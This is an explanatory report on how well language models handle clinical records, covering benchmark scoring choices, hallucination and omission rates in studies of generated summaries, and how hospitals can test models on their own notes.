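For LongHealth, it would be best to rate each of the 1,600 wrong options separately, because the harm depends on which one the model picks. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, "no known allergies" is a more dangerous answer than one that names penicillin and wrongly adds a second drug. Rating the questions instead would be quicker, and it makes the calculation simple:

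weighted score = total weight of the questions answered correctly / total weight of all questions

*IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of how urgently patients in Nigerian primary care need treatment, uses this formula with weights of 1, 2 and 4. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, has a more complicated score that weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24.

The choice of weights can change which model comes first. Suppose that mistakes on 300 of the 400 questions would cause mild harm, on 80 moderate harm and on 20 severe harm. These are the results for three invented models:

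| Model | Errors (mild, moderate, severe) | Accuracy | Weights 1, 2, 4 | Weights 1, 8, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 0, 0 | 87.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% |
| B | 30, 12, 10 | 87.0% | 82.6% | 74.2% |
| C | 0, 0, 5 | 98.8% | 96.3% | 91.5% |

Both sets of weights show that A is safer than B, although their accuracy is the same. They rank A and C differently, because that ranking depends on how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error. NOHARM chose its weights for a statistical reason, by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable, so they don't establish that number. A hospital should ask its own clinicians for it, and fix the weights before seeing any results.

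Weights can also depend on the kind of mistake. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests whether models can judge cancer treatment recommendations, gives the most weight (30% of the score) to not approving a treatment that the evidence doesn't support, and 20% to recognising missing information. Similarly, a tester could penalise a false "no allergies" more heavily than an unnecessary "cannot be answered".

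A weighted score is less precise than a plain average because it depends heavily on a few questions. With weights of 1, 8 and 24, the 400 questions in the example are worth about as much as 119 equally weighted ones, even before allowing for grouping by patient. A high weighted score can still hide a dangerous mistake, as C's does. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by reporting safety-critical errors separately, so that good results elsewhere can't cancel them out. A LongHealth tester could likewise print the number of severe errors next to the accuracy. Zero severe errors would still be weak evidence of safety, because a model that gets 20 independent questions right could have an error rate of up to 14% on such questions.

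## Results on real hospital records

Nobody seems to have published a study that asks the same models the same kinds of question about fictional and real records. Such a study would be the direct way to find out how well a model that scores 87% on LongHealth would read a hospital's own notes. Suites such as CLUE run one set of models on LongHealth and on other clinical tasks, but a difference between two scores could come from the tasks as easily as from the invented patients. Mannhardt and colleagues gave GPT-4 both kinds of note and found far more errors on the real ones, but they had only 12 notes. For now, performance on a ward can only be inferred from studies of real records that used different tasks from LongHealth's.

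### 92 on exams, 44.8 on clinical text

*Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, June 2026) reported that the best model scored 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE, a new benchmark, and therefore handled fewer than half of the benchmark's clinical tasks. *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind BRIDGE, also attributes both scores to one model.

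The scores of 92 and 44.8 come from different models. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, scored 92 on questions from the American medical licensing exam. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8, so comparing scores from two models hardly changes the size of the gap. Treating 44.8 as a share of tasks is a more serious mistake.

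BRIDGE has 87 tasks in nine languages. Hospital notes and case reports supply the text for 68 of them, and online consultations between patients and doctors for the other 19. Wu and colleagues ran 95 models and averaged each model's 87 task scores, although different types of task use different measures. These are the best results for each type when the models had instructions but no worked examples:

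| What the model has to do | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it | DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 |
| Assign a text to a category, such as a diagnosis | gpt-oss-120B | 70.9 |
| Find and label medical terms | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4 |
| Judge how similar two texts are in meaning | HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | 48.5 |
| Summarise | Gemma 2 27B | 34.7 |
| Find events and details such as their timing | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.8 |
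| Write an answer to a question | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.4 |
| Assign standard medical codes | DeepSeek-R1 | 9.9 |

Models did best when they could choose from a short list of labels, as they do in exams. Benchmarks of this size usually score written answers by how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a good answer in different words gets a low score. A score of 18.4 for written answers therefore doesn't mean that 18.4% were right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging different measures may introduce inconsistencies.

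The exam and BRIDGE differ in tasks and scoring as well as texts, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of realism alone. The task may well matter more. Gemma 3 27B scored 39.9 on BRIDGE but answered 89.9% of the five-option content questions in EHRNote-ChatQA correctly. Both tests use real clinical text, so the 50-point difference can't come from one using tidy notes and the other messy ones.

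The effect of worked examples supports this reading. When Wu and colleagues added five randomly chosen examples to the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. The notes were as messy as before, so the model had probably lacked information about which labels the task wanted and in what form. (Asking models to reason step by step helped only 11 of them, and only slightly.)

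BRIDGE contains one pair of tasks that differ only in language. MedNLI tests in English whether a model can tell if one clinical statement follows from another, and RuMedNLI is a full Russian translation of it. Every model did better in English, so an English LongHealth score is probably somewhat too optimistic for a hospital that writes its notes in another language. A similar comparison for realism, with the same questions about a tidy and a messy version of each record, would be much more informative about LongHealth than the gap between 92 and 44.8.

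The models in the paper date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Wu and colleagues recommend the benchmark as a way to narrow the choice of models before a more expensive evaluation.

### Twenty-nine yes-or-no questions about each note

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), set a much simpler task on real notes. It asked 46 models whether each of 380 patients had each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes, depression or liver disease. The notes were 180 admission notes from the NIH's own hospital and 200 MIMIC discharge summaries, and each prompt covered one condition in one note. The models had no list of options to compare, and the right answer was usually "no".

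The open model Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 72.5 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 72.2 and GPT-4o 70.7. Claude's recall was 66.7%, so it missed a third of the conditions that the human readers had marked. These models are all old now, but the larger open models did as well as the commercial ones, which was good news for hospitals that want to keep notes on their own machines.

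Scores varied widely between conditions. All four model families did well on high blood pressure, with average F1 scores of 93 for both the Claude and GPT models, 80 for Qwen and 77 for Llama. The open models did worst on drug abuse, where Qwen averaged 18 and Llama 12, compared with 77 for Claude and 76 for GPT. Some very small models, which a hospital would probably not choose, lower the open families' averages.

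Rare conditions also get low F1 scores for an arithmetical reason. Only nine of the 380 patients had drug abuse marked in the answer key. Suppose a model finds all nine but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 371, or about 19 patients. With TP for correct "yes" answers, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN) = 18 / (18 + 19 + 0) ≈ 0.49

For high blood pressure, which 192 patients had, the same 5% rate of false alarms would give an F1 of about 0.98. With only nine patients, chance also has a large effect, and the 95% interval for Claude's score on drug abuse runs from 52 to 90.

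The answer key also has weaknesses. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the MIMIC notes, while a senior radiologist supervised and spot-checked. No two people labelled the same note independently. The key records anaemia from blood loss in 26.5% of the MIMIC patients and 0.6% of the NIH patients, and peptic ulcer disease in 23.5% and 4.4% respectively. The hospitals treat different patients, but the two labellers may also have applied different standards. Twelve models, from Qwen and three companies' model families, scored between 70.3 and 72.5. They may be about equally good, but mistakes in the key would also keep good models' scores down to a similar level.

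The prompt also didn't tell the models whether to count a condition that the patient no longer had. If a note mentions an episode of depression ten years ago, either answer to a question about depression could be justified. LongHealth can settle such questions because it invents its patients, but a doctor who asks a model "Does she have depression?" may not notice the ambiguity.

The open models did slightly better on longer notes, perhaps because long notes repeat important facts. This is weak evidence about long records, because the median note had only 1,043 words at the NIH and 1,553 in MIMIC, while even the shortest LongHealth case has more than 5,000.

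### Summaries with inventions and omissions

When a model writes freely, it can leave out facts or add new ones, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure either error. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 randomly chosen visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They instructed it not to add any information. Two emergency physicians in training compared each summary with the original note.

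In the study, 33% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, 42% included invented information, 47% left out something relevant, and 10% contradicted the note. The notes had a median length of about 800 words, so their length can't explain the errors. The version of GPT-4 tested, from June 2023, is now outdated, but the same errors are worth checking for in newer models.

Some of the errors arose because the test used de-identified notes. The most common kind of invention, 15 of 48, was filling in text that the de-identification software had removed. The most dangerous error in the study was one of these. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, likely due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine. A model working inside the hospital would see the original words, so de-identified notes can make it look worse than it would be in use. Fictional notes avoid this problem because nothing has to be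 removed from them.

Most of the other invented details were things that usually appear in such a summary. GPT-4 made up outpatient appointments 11 times and advice on when to come back seven times. A model makes a similar error when it gives the usual dose of a drug without finding it in the record. The most common omissions were findings from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur or a cut.

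The errors were mostly minor. An experienced emergency physician rated their potential for harm on a scale from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm or worse.

Other studies report much lower error rates, partly because they count something else. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found inventions in 1.47% of them. If a summary has 30 sentences and errors are independent, the chance of at least one invention is

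1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36

That is close to the 42% that Williams and colleagues found, though the match may be a coincidence because the two studies used different notes and prompts. A rate per sentence can sound reassuring even when a third of the documents contain invented information.

### A commercial tool that used 6% of the notes

LongHealth gives the model every document about the patient, whereas a tool in a hospital has to select documents. In 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a summary tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, across a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

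A fixed limit on the input may explain part of this. According to a trial description on Syfrah, Epic's chart summary tool accepts at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes. For a patient with 500 notes, 30 would be 6% of them. And 24,000 characters is roughly 4,000 English words, which is shorter than even the shortest LongHealth case.

A summary with low coverage can still be good, because half the words in hospital records are duplicates and 30 recent notes may be all a doctor needs to understand the current stay. But a tool that has used 6% of the notes has no basis for saying that a patient never had a cardiac stress test. It could also miss an old allergy or the end of a treatment. A high LongHealth score for the underlying model wouldn't rule out these errors, because the model could read perfectly and still never receive the relevant note.

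To measure accuracy, the researchers built a program that splits a summary into single facts and checks each one. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in 671 summaries as unsupported, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

The figure depends on how accurate the program is. When checked against physicians' judgements on only 295 facts from five summaries, the program agreed on all but nine (96.95%). If all nine were false alarms, the true rate could be nearer 9%, and if all nine were missed errors, it could be nearer 15%. The flagged facts also vary in seriousness, and the total doesn't show how many could have harmed a patient.

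The tool was also inconsistent. When it summarised the same case twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Both could be accurate and differ only in emphasis, but a doctor who reads one can't know what the other would have included.

In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. The error rate seems to justify the caution of the rest.

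### Comparisons with doctors' own summaries

Williams and colleagues judged GPT-4's summaries against a standard of no errors, which doctors don't meet either. Often one clinician writes the discharge summary and has to gather facts from admission notes, ward rounds, operation reports and test results. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* points out that this person may not have seen much of the patient's care. Several studies have therefore compared summaries by models with summaries by doctors, and the models have often done well.

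The largest comparison covered admissions at five London sites between September 2022 and September 2023. Reviewers checked 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini against the full records. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that the model's drafts were 22.2 percentage points more likely than the clinicians' summaries to be approved with minor edits or none. The model's drafts scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information in 26.2% of cases, compared with 45.1% for the clinicians' summaries. For requested actions and plans after discharge, the rates were 26.8% for the model and 51.5% for the clinicians.

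GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so current models would probably do at least as well. The result also shows how poor ordinary summaries can be. But the reviewers rated the potential for harm at 3 or higher in a quarter of the model's drafts, and the patients were fairly easy to summarise, with a median stay of three days. The comparison may also have been a little unfair to the clinicians, because a doctor can include something in a summary that nobody wrote in the record, and a reviewer who has only the record may count it as a mistake.

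Researchers at Stony Brook University in New York studied longer hospital stays. Spangler (2026) reports in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* that, across 60 cases, physicians preferred GPT-5.2's summary to the doctor's 95% of the time. The model's summaries had fewer clinically relevant omissions, but there was no significant difference in potential harm. With 60 cases, the study could have missed a moderate difference in harm in either direction. Preference is also a weak measure of accuracy, because physicians may prefer a clear, well-organised summary even if one of its doses is wrong.

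Both studies used old cases, so nobody acted on the model's summaries. Stanford Health Care tried a system called MedAgentBrief during real hospital stays. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary, refine it and check it for invented details. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the system linked each statement to its source note and emailed the drafts overnight to the doctors on a ward with 11 attending physicians. The doctors could use, edit or ignore the drafts.

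Over ten weeks, the system wrote 1,274 daily summaries for 384 discharges. Okoone's *Agentic AI tools for hospital course summaries* reports that doctors used its text in 57% of cases and judged that 88% of the unedited summaries posed no risk to patients. They flagged one case for moderate harm, which a later review cleared. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were safer than with ordinary summaries. According to epocrates, it also found no statistically significant time savings, although two thirds of the physicians felt that the tool saved them time.

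A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York tested a tool inside Epic's record system on 100 general medical admissions. Doctors in training changed a smaller share of the model's drafts than of physicians' drafts, but the senior physicians who reviewed the finished texts found more errors in those that the model had drafted. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* links this to people's tendency to trust polished output from a machine. If that is right, the amount of editing is a poor measure of quality, because doctors don't correct errors they overlook.

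These results conflict less than they seem to, because model-written summaries can be better than the average doctor's and still contain errors that a busy reader misses. The version that leaves the hospital matters most for patients, but among these studies, only the NYU pilot compared texts after doctors had worked on them.

### What clinicians ask for

A test is more useful if its questions resemble the ones clinicians ask, and an assistant deployed in a Belgian hospital gives some idea of what they ask. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant, which runs on a university hospital's own computers. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) identifies the hospital as Saint-Luc in Brussels. The assistant uses an open Qwen model and retrieves information from the patient's record, hospital and regional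 documents, and medical literature.

In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 64% of the physicians used it daily. Over 70% of the interactions were for summarising, finding information or drafting notes. The hospital then opened the assistant to everyone, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations over five months. That is about three conversations per user per month, compared with 17 in the pilot. Some users must have joined late, so the real rate was higher, but pilot volunteers are probably keener than their colleagues.

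LongHealth covers only part of this work. Its extraction questions resemble requests for a piece of information, except that they come with five answer options. It has no tasks like summarising or drafting, where the model must decide what is important and can invent or omit facts. Its questions also stand alone, whereas conversations in the pilot had several turns, as in EHRNote-ChatQA. The assistant also has to search for its material, which adds the kind of coverage problem that affected Epic's tool.

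The published categories are too broad to show how often clinicians ask whether something never happened or what order events happened in. A request like "Summarise her cancer treatment" doesn't explicitly ask the model to sort events, but the model has to do so to answer it. Negation and sorting could therefore matter more in practice than the number of explicit questions about them suggests.

Users sent less feedback after the pilot. Yuksel concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring, because people report less once a tool becomes routine. Fewer complaints could mean that the assistant had improved, or that users had stopped noticing or reporting its mistakes.

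Other hospitals are likely to face the same question soon. Stanford's ChatEHR, a similar tool, had 1,450 users among about 7,000 eligible clinicians by mid-January 2026. Penn Medicine had around 70 clinicians testing its own.

### How data, tasks and metrics mislead

Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* that benchmark comparisons often fail to capture how well models work in practice. They attribute this to the choice of data, tasks and metrics. They recommend evaluating models in the context where people will use them and being open about how the experiment worked.

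The data are the easiest part of an evaluation to criticise. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites a review in the medical journal *JAMA* in which only 5% of evaluations of language models used real patient data. Real data can also mislead, as the blanks in the San Francisco notes did. The London patients were all real, but their three-day stays can't show how well a model handles a three-month stay.

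For tasks, a study of real stroke patients' records shows how much depends on the mix. *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* reports that its system answered 89% of questions correctly. It got 95% right on what the study calls default items and 77% on questions specific to the patient. For these figures to average 89%, about two thirds of the questions must have been default items:

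0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 77% ≈ 89%

A hospital that needs only the patient-specific answers should expect a score of 77%. The overall score is similar to the 87% that large models get on LongHealth, but there is no reason to think the two tests have the same mix of easy and hard questions.

Metrics can change the impression even when the answers stay the same. Mukherjee and colleagues' 380 notes and 29 conditions make 11,020 questions, of which the right answer was "yes" for 1,666. From the precision and recall of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it must have missed about 555 conditions and wrongly reported about 299, so

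accuracy = 1 − (555 + 299) / 11,020 ≈ 92%

The same answers can be reported as 92% accuracy or an F1 score of 72. A program that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 85% without finding a single disease. Recall is the most useful of these measures if the hospital's main worry is missed conditions, and precision if it is false alarms.

Agrawal and colleagues' argument gives equal reason to distrust the unfavourable 44.8 and the favourable 87% on LongHealth as verdicts on clinical AI. A low benchmark score is still a good reason to reject a model, because a model that can't find a dose in a tidy fictional record is unlikely to find it in a messy real one.

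### Testing a model on the hospital's own notes

A hospital can run the missing comparison itself. Its clinicians would write questions of the same kinds about fictional and local records, following the same rules, and ask each question once with five options and once without. The records should be of similar length. The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Records | Five options | Written answers |
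|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 90% | 76% |
| The hospital's own | 86% | 61% |

Here the model scores 4 points lower on real records than on fictional ones when it is given answer options, and 15 points lower when it is not. The hospital would learn that a multiple-choice score on fictional records is a fair guide to the same test on its own notes, but a bad guide to how well the model answers doctors. If the hospital tested several models, it could also see whether fictional records rank them in the same order as real ones.

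The questions should cover the tasks clinicians want help with, in proportion to how often they need that help. A log of real requests, like the one in Brussels, is a better source than a committee's guess. The patients should be a random sample of recent admissions, because people who pick cases by hand tend to avoid incomplete or confusing records.

Spreading the same number of questions over more patients is also better. With a correlation of 0.08 between answers about the same patient, 1,000 questions about 50 patients give as much information as about 400 independent questions, while 1,000 questions about 200 patients give as much as about 760. However, someone has to read four times as many records.

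Two clinicians should answer at least some of the questions independently. Mukherjee and colleagues couldn't measure how often their readers would have disagreed, so they couldn't tell how much of a model's error rate came from the answer key rather than the model. If two doctors disagree on 10% of the answers, the test may be unable to distinguish a model that scores 90% from a better one.

Testers should save the text that the tool passed to the model for every question. Without that text, they can't tell whether an answer was wrong because the model misread the notes or because the search missed the right one. A better model would help with misreading, but if the search failed, the hospital needs to change the search or raise the limit on the number of notes.

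*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) argues that overall quality ratings of summaries are subjective and that reviewers often disagree about them, so it proposes checking for key facts instead. For a patient with a new heart drug, clinicians might list the drug, its dose, the reason for it and the date of the next blood test, then count how many appear correctly in the summary. This catches omissions, but invented facts need a separate check because a summary can include every key fact and still contain a false one.

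A program can help by splitting the summary into single statements and looking for support for each in the record, as the one in the Epic study did. But the record itself can be wrong. If a paragraph copied from last week lists a drug that the doctors have since stopped, the program will find support for the outdated statement that the patient still takes it. A clinician should therefore check a sample of the statements that passed as well as those that failed.

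The hospital should give the doctors' own summaries the same check, without telling the reviewers who wrote each one. It should also test the version a doctor has edited. Fictional patients are useful for this because a tester can put a wrong dose in a draft, or leave out an allergy, and count how many doctors correct the error, without risk to anyone.

A local test goes out of date when the supplier changes the model, the search or the prompt, so the hospital needs to keep its questions and rerun them after each change. It should also keep checking a random sample of answers from daily use. Checking a few dozen a week would reveal a large increase in errors fairly quickly, even if no one complained.
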